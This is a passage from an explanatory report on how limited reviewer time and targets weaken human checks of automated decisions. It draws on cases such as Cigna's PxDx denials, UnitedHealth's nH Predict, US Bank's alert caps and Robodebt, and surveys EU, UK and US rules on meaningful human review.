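Of these studies, the patent research isolates the effect of time best, but examiners had no AI recommendation to confirm. When they ran short of time they granted the patent, because the office grants patents unless someone finds a reason to reject them. A reviewer of AI output who runs short of time would similarly confirm the recommendation. A cut in review time should therefore lead to more wrong approvals if the software is too lenient and more wrong refusals if it is too strict. The laboratory experiments that showed participants the advice together with the case support this prediction. However, the size of the patent effect can't be applied to AI review, since losing two hours out of 19 is very different from losing ten minutes out of 12.

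The effect of a target depends on what it counts. The mortgage officers and the Chinese loan officers got credit for loans, so they had a reason to look for a way around a refusal. If a bank instead counts completed files, like the output per hour that Kabbage's executives discussed, a reviewer gets the same credit for confirming a refusal as for overturning it, and confirming is usually quicker. The fact that the approval gap narrows at month-end therefore does not support setting a completed-files target for people who review refusals.

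Performance pay is also harder to apply to refusals, because a bank seldom learns which refusals were wrong. In the Indian experiment, the researchers knew the outcome for five of the six files because a bank had already made those loans. A real reviewer whose bonus depends mainly on avoiding defaults could protect that bonus by refusing every doubtful applicant.

Heavy workloads don't always lead to worse decisions, because an office can let its queue grow. Reviewers then keep their time per case, and applicants wait longer. *Barriers to Reentry*, a study of American mortgages, uses loan officers' workload as a source of delays that push closing beyond 60 days. Researchers who looked only for errors in an office that let its queue grow might find no effect of workload, even though applicants were waiting longer.

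The patent results also seem to conflict with the research by Fuster and colleagues, in which faster online mortgage lenders had no more defaults than slower lenders. But those lenders had technology that removed some of the work, whereas a promoted patent examiner must do the same search in fewer hours. If a bank shortens reviews but its reviewers still have to do the same work, the patent results are more relevant.

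## What inquiries, lawsuits and audits found in working systems

Investigators, courts and regulators can obtain documents that researchers rarely see, such as the scorecards managers send to reviewers or memos about how many alerts staff can handle. But they usually take up a case because something seems to have gone wrong. In a lawsuit, each side also presents the facts that help it, so some of the accounts below are still in dispute.

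### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check claims for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who has to approve the denial. This is still a prior review, even though the patient has already had the treatment, because it comes before Cigna refuses to pay.

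In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in batches over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica attributes the average to internal company documents and doesn't show the calculation. Because the doctors signed denials in batches, the figure is presumably the total time divided by the number of claims, not the time a doctor spent looking at any single claim. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about 10 seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

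The number of claims per doctor is more informative. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Reading each patient's file for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about thirty doctors. Even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong by a factor of ten, this doctor can't have read the files. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, although ProPublica doesn't mention a quota.

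The reviews were short because longer ones would have cost too much. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a medical director reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without reviewing them this way. In 2014 its officials considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews would have used up that saving. Cigna added the test to the list. Its doctors' lack of time was thus part of the system's design, unlike the backlog at a bank that receives more referrals than it expected.

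Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks with PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It describes the software as simple code-matching without AI. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims because the savings go to employers and other clients. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. The company says medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

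Most of this is compatible with what ProPublica reported. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the software checked about 5 million claims in two months and Cigna promptly paid about 4.7 million of them. Prompt payment benefits the doctors who sent the bills, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the other 300,000 claims. A reviewing doctor can compare two codes in about a second, but the software has already done that. To add anything, the doctor would have to notice a medical reason for the test that the code left out, which usually means opening the patient's records.

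More time would not have fixed every error. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through a Cigna plan. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so that doctor's mistake seems to have come from how Cigna judged medical need. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could correct few of the errors its medical directors let through.

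Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but allowed some of them to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The judge allowed these claims because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

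One of the three named plaintiffs withdrew in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone in the same position, and one in March 2027 for the last written arguments on that request. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had not yet decided how long the doctors spent on each claim, or whether that was long enough.

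### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth Group, another large American insurer, owns naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on the experience of similar patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, review continuing stays. They can approve more days but can't deny them. If a coordinator isn't sure that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors.

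The health news site STAT reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days its software predicted. In *Denied by AI*, its account for the Online Journalism Awards, STAT says employees had to keep almost exactly to the predictions or risk losing their jobs. If the software predicts 16.6 days for each of 100 patients, the total is 1,660 days, and a 1% margin allows 16.6 extra days across the group. One patient who needed to stay twice as long as predicted would use all of them.

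This target concerns the outcome of a review, not its speed. A coordinator could spend an hour on every patient and still miss the target by approving the days that patients needed. When the prediction is too low, staff have a reason to shorten the stay and get no credit for discovering the error.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says that only doctors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. Coordinators use the predictions to plan for the patient's discharge and to help set review dates. A naviHealth spokesman quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* said that the predictions "are estimates only".

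Even on the company's account, the software can influence the result. A coordinator may schedule the review of whether coverage should end for the day the software predicts a patient will be ready to leave. A doctor may then judge the case independently, but a later review might have given the patient another week. Some evidence also suggests that doctors used the predictions. STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a naviHealth medical director who cited an estimate of 16.6 days in finding that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The patient's insurer was Security Health Plan, another naviHealth client, so the case doesn't show how doctors treated UnitedHealth's own members.

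The families of patients and other policyholders sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are about whether the company broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

A later ruling may settle the dispute over the target. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. If naviHealth punished staff for departing from the predictions, those documents should show it. The court also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth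 and nH Predict in 2019. But the company adopted the software and naviHealth's management at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed. UnitedHealth also says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. If so, the software couldn't directly explain a rise in denials there.

In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The court had not ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors.

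### Overrides in Polish employment offices

Poland's system for profiling job seekers assigned each person a category, and advisers changed it in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system.

The adviser interviewed each job seeker and entered the answers to 24 questions. The software then placed the person in one of three categories, which determined what help the office could offer. People in the third category, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, could receive only a narrow range of help. Advisers could change a category they thought was wrong, and they had to record a reason only if they changed it.

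As in the earlier model of override paperwork, an adviser with a heavy workload would have needed to be fairly sure of a mistake before spending time on the paperwork. A written record also lets a manager see who disagreed with the software. The EDPS notes that reviewers in general may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Some Polish managers made this risk clear by discouraging or forbidding changes.

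Advisers may have agreed with most of the categories. An adviser who expected a bad result could also have entered a different answer before the software calculated the category, and this would not have counted as an override. Still, 24 questions are unlikely to have placed more than 99% of people in the category that an experienced adviser would have chosen independently.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system because parliament had let a minister decide which personal data it used, when a statute should have set this out. The government abolished profiling in 2019, and no court decided whether the advisers' check was adequate.

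### US Bank and the alerts nobody saw

If an organisation limits the number of cases it sends to reviewers, it can miss most of what they should find, even when they have enough time for each case. US Bank did this with alerts, which are software warnings about transactions that might involve money laundering. An investigator had to close each alert or escalate it, and the bank had to report suspicious transactions to the government.

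American prosecutors found that from 2009 to 2014 the bank capped the number of alerts based on how many its staff could handle, instead of setting the thresholds by risk. The bank admitted the facts in an agreement with the US Department of Justice in February 2018. Suppose 20 investigators can each close 10 alerts a day and a risk-based threshold would produce 500. A manager can hire 30 more investigators, let the queue grow by 300 alerts a day, or raise the threshold until the software produces only 200. The last choice leaves no backlog, and the investigators may do each review properly, but no measure of their work includes the 300 missing alerts.

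The bank had strong evidence that its thresholds were too high. Its staff tested samples of transactions just below them, and in November 2011 they concluded that between 30% and 80% of those they reviewed had led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank didn't lower the thresholds, and in 2012 it stopped the tests. After it changed its methods, it looked again at six months of earlier transactions, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports that it had failed to make at the time. Only about 9% of those alerts led to a report, so most of the extra work would have found nothing.

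The prosecutors also found that the bank hid the caps from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Penalties from the Department of Justice, the Comptroller, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, totalled $613 million. They covered the caps and other failings, including a late report about a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business. The bank accepted responsibility and said it had strengthened its controls. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after two years if it kept to the agreement. In 2020 FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 after finding that subordinates had warned the executive about the caps and the shortage of staff.

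This case has the firmest evidence of those here that a lack of reviewers' time caused harm, because the bank admitted that it set the caps according to staffing and later counted some of what it had missed. The investigators may never have felt hurried, so a survey asking whether they had enough time for each alert might have found no problem.

### UK recruiters and low-scoring candidates

At US Bank, cases below the threshold never reached a reviewer. In UK recruitment, the ICO found that low-scoring candidates often nominally reached a manager but got little attention. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) says the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers in the year before it published its findings on 31 March 2026.

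The recruitment software scores candidates on things like written applications and skills tests. Most employers regarded the scores as advice, because a hiring manager looked at them and chose who advanced. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence suggesting that the scores were more than advice. Managers were often unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom, and employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications.

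In the ICO's case study, an unnamed employer's software labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore fully automated, even though the manager made the final click. The detail about glancing comes from this one example. The ICO's general finding is more cautious and doesn't include a time per candidate.

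Suppose a manager has ten hours to choose 10 people to interview from 500 applicants, of whom software has rated 50 green, 150 amber and 300 red. Dividing the time equally gives each applicant 72 seconds, which may be too little to judge anyone. If the manager instead spends ten minutes on each green applicant, 100 minutes remain for the other 450, or about 13 seconds each. This is a sensible way to find 10 good people if the ratings are even moderately accurate, but a capable applicant wrongly rated red has almost no chance of being noticed.

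The employer loses little from such a mistake, because it can fill the vacancy from the green group, while the applicant loses the job. So the manager, as in Lijo's model, has little reason to look for it. With another five hours, the manager might only spend longer reading the green applications. Overrides could also make the review look more careful than it is. A manager who turns down 40 of the 50 green candidates often disagrees with the software, but none of those decisions helps an applicant it marked red.

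Some employers reject job applicants without involving a person. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources staff said they fully automated rejections. The figure is only a rough guide, because Zinc sells services to recruiters and the answers depend on how respondents understood "automated".

The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and all of them committed to act on its recommendations. It did not announce any fines with the report. Employers can either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards, which the ICO explains in draft guidance.

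### Robodebt and the wrong formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, put volume before accuracy on a much larger scale. The government compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, it calculated a debt by spreading the annual income evenly over the year.

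Suppose someone earned A$13,000 from July to December, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads the earnings across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. The person then seems to have earned A$500 a fortnight while reporting no income, and to owe the government money for benefits they were entitled to.

Staff had previously investigated a limited number of mismatches each year and could ask an employer when someone had worked. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the automated version introduced in 2016 removed most of this human involvement, and that its removal was a key factor in the harm. People who received a notice had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. But in the scheme's first year, before the online system, staff still worked on the cases, and this gave people little protection because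 the staff were instructed to use the same wrong averaging formula.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

### Would more time have helped?

If the organisations had given their reviewers much more time and changed nothing else, the results would have differed widely between the cases.

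| Case | What stood in the way of a useful check | Likely effect of more time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Too little time to open patients' files, and strict coverage rules | Doctors could have found medical reasons that the codes left out, but not overcome a bad rule |
| UnitedHealth | A reported target for the length of stays, with staff afraid of dismissal | Small, if longer stays still counted against staff |
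| Poland | Heavy workloads, recorded overrides and disapproving managers | Some, but only in offices that allowed overrides |
| US Bank | Too few investigators, so the bank suppressed alerts | Large, if the bank had used the extra hours to lower its thresholds |
| UK recruitment | Many applicants and little reason to read low scorers | Uncertain, because managers might have spent it on high scorers |
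| Robodebt | An unlawful formula and hardly any reviewers | Almost none, if staff still had to apply the formula |

Time pressure was most clearly the cause of poor review at Cigna and US Bank. Managers at both companies first decided how much to spend on review, and that determined how much checking was done. Even the most careful person could not have read 121,000 files in two months or investigated an alert that the software never raised, so it would be wrong to blame lazy doctors or investigators.

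Authority and fear seem to have mattered more in Poland and, if STAT's account is right, at naviHealth. The EDPS gives another example of missing authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so more time to study the results would not have allowed it to change any grades.

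These causes also reinforce one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A Polish adviser with ten minutes per job seeker had only an impression to go on, and would have been foolish to argue for an override. With an hour, the adviser might have built a case that even a doubtful manager would accept. Extra time can therefore give reviewers some authority in practice, though not if their manager forbids overrides altogether.

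### How the cases came to light

These cases are not a fair sample of human review. ProPublica could report on Cigna because former employees talked and internal spreadsheets reached journalists. Courts heard about PxDx and nH Predict because those insurers had promised their members that doctors would decide, which gave members grounds to sue. A lender that never made such a promise could review loans just as quickly without facing a similar lawsuit. Organisations where short reviews work well don't attract investigations, so these six bad cases don't show that hurried review usually fails.

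The selection can also hide bad practice. If only one in twenty people appeals a denial, as Cigna expected, a company can make many mistakes before anyone notices a pattern. Rejected job applicants have even less evidence, because they don't see the other applications or the scores. The ICO's findings depend less on scandal, since the regulator approached employers to learn how they used the software. But it did not choose them at random, and the 16 organisations it wrote to were ones it already suspected of automating decisions.

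## What laws and supervisors expect of a reviewer's time

The main EU, UK and US rules on automated lending decisions set no minimum time for a human review. They describe what a reviewer must do or be able to do, such as consider the relevant evidence and change the result. A very short review can still break these rules if it leaves too little time to consider the evidence. Each organisation has to judge how long is enough, and may learn whether a regulator agrees only after someone complains.

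### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, says an organisation may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

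Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether a hurried check takes a decision outside it depends on what "solely" means. In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities expect human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

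If a bank gives its reviewers two minutes per referral, a reviewer can consider everything relevant when the only problem is an income with two digits swapped, but not when the file holds two years of accounts. The same time limit could therefore leave some of the bank's refusals outside Article 22 and bring others within it.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in their legal protection, because the bureau would not have to explain the score and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated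 it.

The court did not set an override rate or review time for deciding when a lender draws strongly on a score, but review time is still useful evidence. If reviewers have two minutes per file and confirm 98% of the refusals that a low score suggests, the lender will struggle to show that anything else mattered much, although an accurate score could also produce 98% agreement. The ruling also makes a credit bureau's legal duties depend partly on how carefully a lender's staff read their files, which the bureau can't observe.

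The largest recent penalty was for decisions that had no adequate human check. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. Software had suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, and that the case will go to appeal. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. The fine gives companies a strong reason to include a person in the process, but it doesn't establish how much time that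 person needs.

The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, found that a compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. In October 2026 Rijo still described the article in its original form.

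### Two newer EU laws

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight more directly. Under Article 14, companies that make "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Software that assesses whether an individual can repay a loan generally counts as high-risk.

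Neither article mentions time. A regulator could read "necessary support" to include enough working hours, but a bank could equally argue that it means training and a helpdesk. Article 14 may affect review time more through its design requirements, because a reviewer needs less time with a clearer file, and only the software's maker may be able to make the file clearer.

Banks do not have to comply with either article yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and recruitment. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing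 companies.

Since 20 November 2026, EU member states have had to apply Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. The consumer can get an explanation of the assessment, respond to it, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the credit decision.

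The directive's right to a review covers any credit assessment that "involves" automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. If the applicant with 615 points had applied to a bank in the EU, and a reviewer had spent twelve careful minutes on her referral before refusing, Article 22 would probably not apply, because the decision was not solely automated. But she could still ask for a review under the directive, because a computer produced her score. An EU lender therefore can't avoid review requests by checking more cases in advance, and needs enough staff to review cases both before a decision and on request afterwards. Article 18(8) doesn't specify how long the second review should take, or whether a different person must do it.

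### The UK's choice between checking first and answering challenges

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog). A UK lender can now generally automate a significant decision if it provides those safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

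Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Article 22C requires an organisation that makes such a decision to give people information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Neither article defines "meaningful" by time, but Article 22D allows a government minister to specify by regulation which kinds of case do or don't involve a person meaningfully. The UK could therefore presumably introduce a workload limit without a new Act of Parliament.

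For now, organisations have to work from the ICO's draft guidance. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the older guidance will stay available until the final version is ready, and the new guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The draft sets no review time, but it lists tasks that take time. When someone asks for human intervention, the ICO expects the organisation to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. The reviewer should consider these and any new evidence the person sends, and the organisation should record how the review was done. For the applicant refused over a £900 debt, this means reading the credit report, the bank statement and anything she encloses. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary has not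 done what the ICO describes, even if they spend ten minutes reading it.

Checking a sample of decisions can't replace review on request, because each person who asks has a right to have their own case reviewed. Suppose a bank's auditors check 10% of automatic refusals each month, and a refused applicant requests a review. There is a 90% chance that no auditor has seen her case. Even if one has, that auditor did not have the evidence she now wants to submit, and she had no chance to explain it.

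UK law also gives a busy lender a reason to stop reviewing cases in advance. The bank whose ten reviewers have two minutes for each of 1,800 daily referrals could instead automate all 1,800 decisions. If 5% of the applicants then asked for a review, the same staff would have 40 minutes for each of the 90 requests. Those applicants would get a far better review, but the other 1,710 would get none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many errors a two-minute check would have caught.

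The 5% is a guess, and the bank can influence it. The ICO notes that incomplete or unclear explanations can lead people to exercise their rights unnecessarily, which creates extra work. If a refusal letter names the unpaid debt, an applicant who has paid it can send proof, and one who knows the debt is real may accept the decision. A vague letter could prompt both to ask for a review without giving the reviewer anything useful. A bank could also reduce requests by making them difficult, so a low number doesn't show that its decisions are good.

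### Rules in the United States

California has the most explicit American definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, and the main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. Under these rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology legally counts as having replaced the human decision.

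The duty to analyse other relevant information comes closest to a requirement about time. A reviewer who confirms fifty refusals in ten seconds can't have done that analysis, whatever their training and authority. But the definition gives borrowers limited protection, because California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy law, including much of the data banks collect from loan applicants. The definition should matter more for employers and landlords.

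Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, but the Act doesn't require a person to check the refusal. A notice that lists an unpaid debt helps an applicant who has repaid it, but she still has to find the mistake and persuade the lender or the credit bureau to correct it.

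American bank supervisors have concentrated on whether the model works. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. This demanding standard applies to the team that tests a credit score, not to the reviewer who handles a single referral, so a bank could test its score thoroughly while giving reviewers two minutes per file. The FDIC's caution about overrides even gives a bank some reason to keep reviewers from disagreeing with the score.

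Careful prior review has different legal effects under these laws:

| Law | Position for lenders in December 2026 | Effect of a careful check before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | The decision is no longer solely automated, so the article doesn't apply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 | Helps to meet the duty of oversight |
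| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Member states must apply it since 20 November 2026 | The applicant can still ask for a review |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Main duties start on 1 January 2027; much bank data is exempt | The rules don't apply to the decision |

### Guidance on workload

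The Dutch Data Protection Authority discusses time much more directly than these laws do. In its consultation draft of March 2025, it warns that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the review will be. It also says there is "no ideal time unit", because the right amount depends on the context.

The draft includes questions for organisations about how much time reviewers usually have for a case, how this relates to the kind of decision, how many cases they assess on an average day, and whether there is a daily minimum. These simple questions make it harder to give a misleading answer. For example, if a manager reports 15 minutes per case and 60 cases per reviewer per day, each reviewer would need to work 15 hours a day.

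The authority also warns that reviewers with a daily quota or a commercial target may not have enough time, or may not take it. The alien-puzzle experiment fits the second possibility, since people took only 41 seconds when 60 were recommended. A target for outcomes can do similar damage. In one of the draft's examples, a company that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, an instruction that more time per claim would do little to offset.

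The final guidelines came out on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Organisations responding to the draft had asked whether the guidance would be binding or advisory, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The Dutch government's notice, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), presents it as examples and questions to help organisations. A company that can't answer the questions about workload would not break the law for that reason alone, but it would have little evidence to show an investigator who asked whether its reviews were real.

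The EDPS calls on organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review", in a document that it says is not a legal interpretation. It also sets out four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the power to override, and suitable intentions. Time is not one of the four, so a reviewer could meet them all and still have only ten seconds to decide. The EDPS therefore treats time as an additional working condition that the organisation must provide.

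Ben Wagner, whose research both authorities cite, proposed criteria for real human agency that do include the time a person has for the task, along with their qualifications, the support they receive and their access to information. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people act as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. One example is content moderation on a large social network, where poorly paid workers typically had a few seconds to judge each post that an algorithm had flagged.

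A test that combines several criteria is harder to pass with a token review. An employer could meet a time criterion by having staff keep each file open for five minutes, but it would also have to show that they were qualified and could see the evidence. But the test gives no clear result when a reviewer meets some criteria and not others. A skilled underwriter with 90 seconds might review a simple file better than a new recruit with ten minutes.

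The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests presuming that a system is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a tool that Durham's police force introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the custody decisions but often followed the rating. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the officers failed to check, but under the presumption the organisation would have to show that its reviewers assess cases. The organisation also holds the records that could show this.

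### How reply deadlines create pressure

The UK and EU rules set no minimum time for a review, but they normally require organisations to reply within one month. The ICO does not include a shortage of reviewers among its grounds for extending that limit.

A software fault can leave reviewers with the least time per case when the software is wrong most often. Suppose a bank's ten reviewers handle only review requests, and each review takes 40 minutes. They can complete 1,800 reviews in a month of 20 working days. If a faulty software update then prompts 4,500 requests at once, reviewing them properly would take 50 working days. To answer everyone within the month, the same staff would have to cut each review to 16 minutes.

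The bank has better choices than hurrying the reviews. If the 4,500 refusals share one cause, it can correct the software, rerun all the applications and send only the remaining disputes to reviewers. It could also borrow trained staff from another team. But a manager who looks only at the share of requests answered on time has no reason to prefer these choices, because hurried reviews produce the same figure.

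If reviewers also write the explanations given to applicants, longer explanations leave them less time to reconsider other cases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply such an explanation.

The American 30-day limit puts pressure on prior review instead, because it applies to the original decision. On day 29, a reviewer might still be waiting for an employer to confirm an applicant's income. Refusing would meet the deadline and expose the bank to no loss from default, while approving without confirmation would be risky, so the pressure probably favours refusal. In the patent office, where examiners must find a reason before they can reject an application, a shortage of time favoured approval.

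Abolishing the deadlines would be a poor remedy, because an understaffed office could then let requests wait for months, and a correct answer might come after the applicant had lost the car or the flat. Adding a minimum review time would prevent organisations from meeting the deadlines by shortening reviews. They would have to employ enough staff or make fewer decisions that people want to challenge.

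### Minimum times or accountable managers

This gap is the main argument for regulating review time or staffing. A regulator can use computer logs to check whether reviews met a minimum time, without judging the quality of each decision. At Cigna, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even a one-minute minimum would have required about 2,000 hours of work, more than one person could have done in that time. A legal minimum would also protect reviewers from their managers, since they could refuse a quota that broke it.

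US federal laboratory rules already limit the workload of people who screen cervical smears for cancer. Each person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. At 100 slides in eight hours, the average is 4.8 minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories to use the limit as a performance target, which helps keep the maximum from becoming the normal pace.

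Such a limit suits slide review better than loan review because slides resemble one another, while one loan referral may need five minutes and the next 40. A fixed minimum time would not fit such varied cases. Lenders could also respond by sending fewer cases to human reviewers, as US Bank did with its alerts. In the UK, they could lawfully drop human review before many decisions take effect.

With a staffing rule, the regulator would not have to choose one number for all cases. It could ask a bank to time careful reviews of a sample of files, estimate the total work and show that it had enough people. The bank in the first example, with 240 routine files and 60 hard ones a day, would need ten reviewers. It would need more if a larger share of its files were hard, even if the total number stayed the same. The bank would still have an incentive to time its fastest staff, so someone independent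 would have to check the sample.

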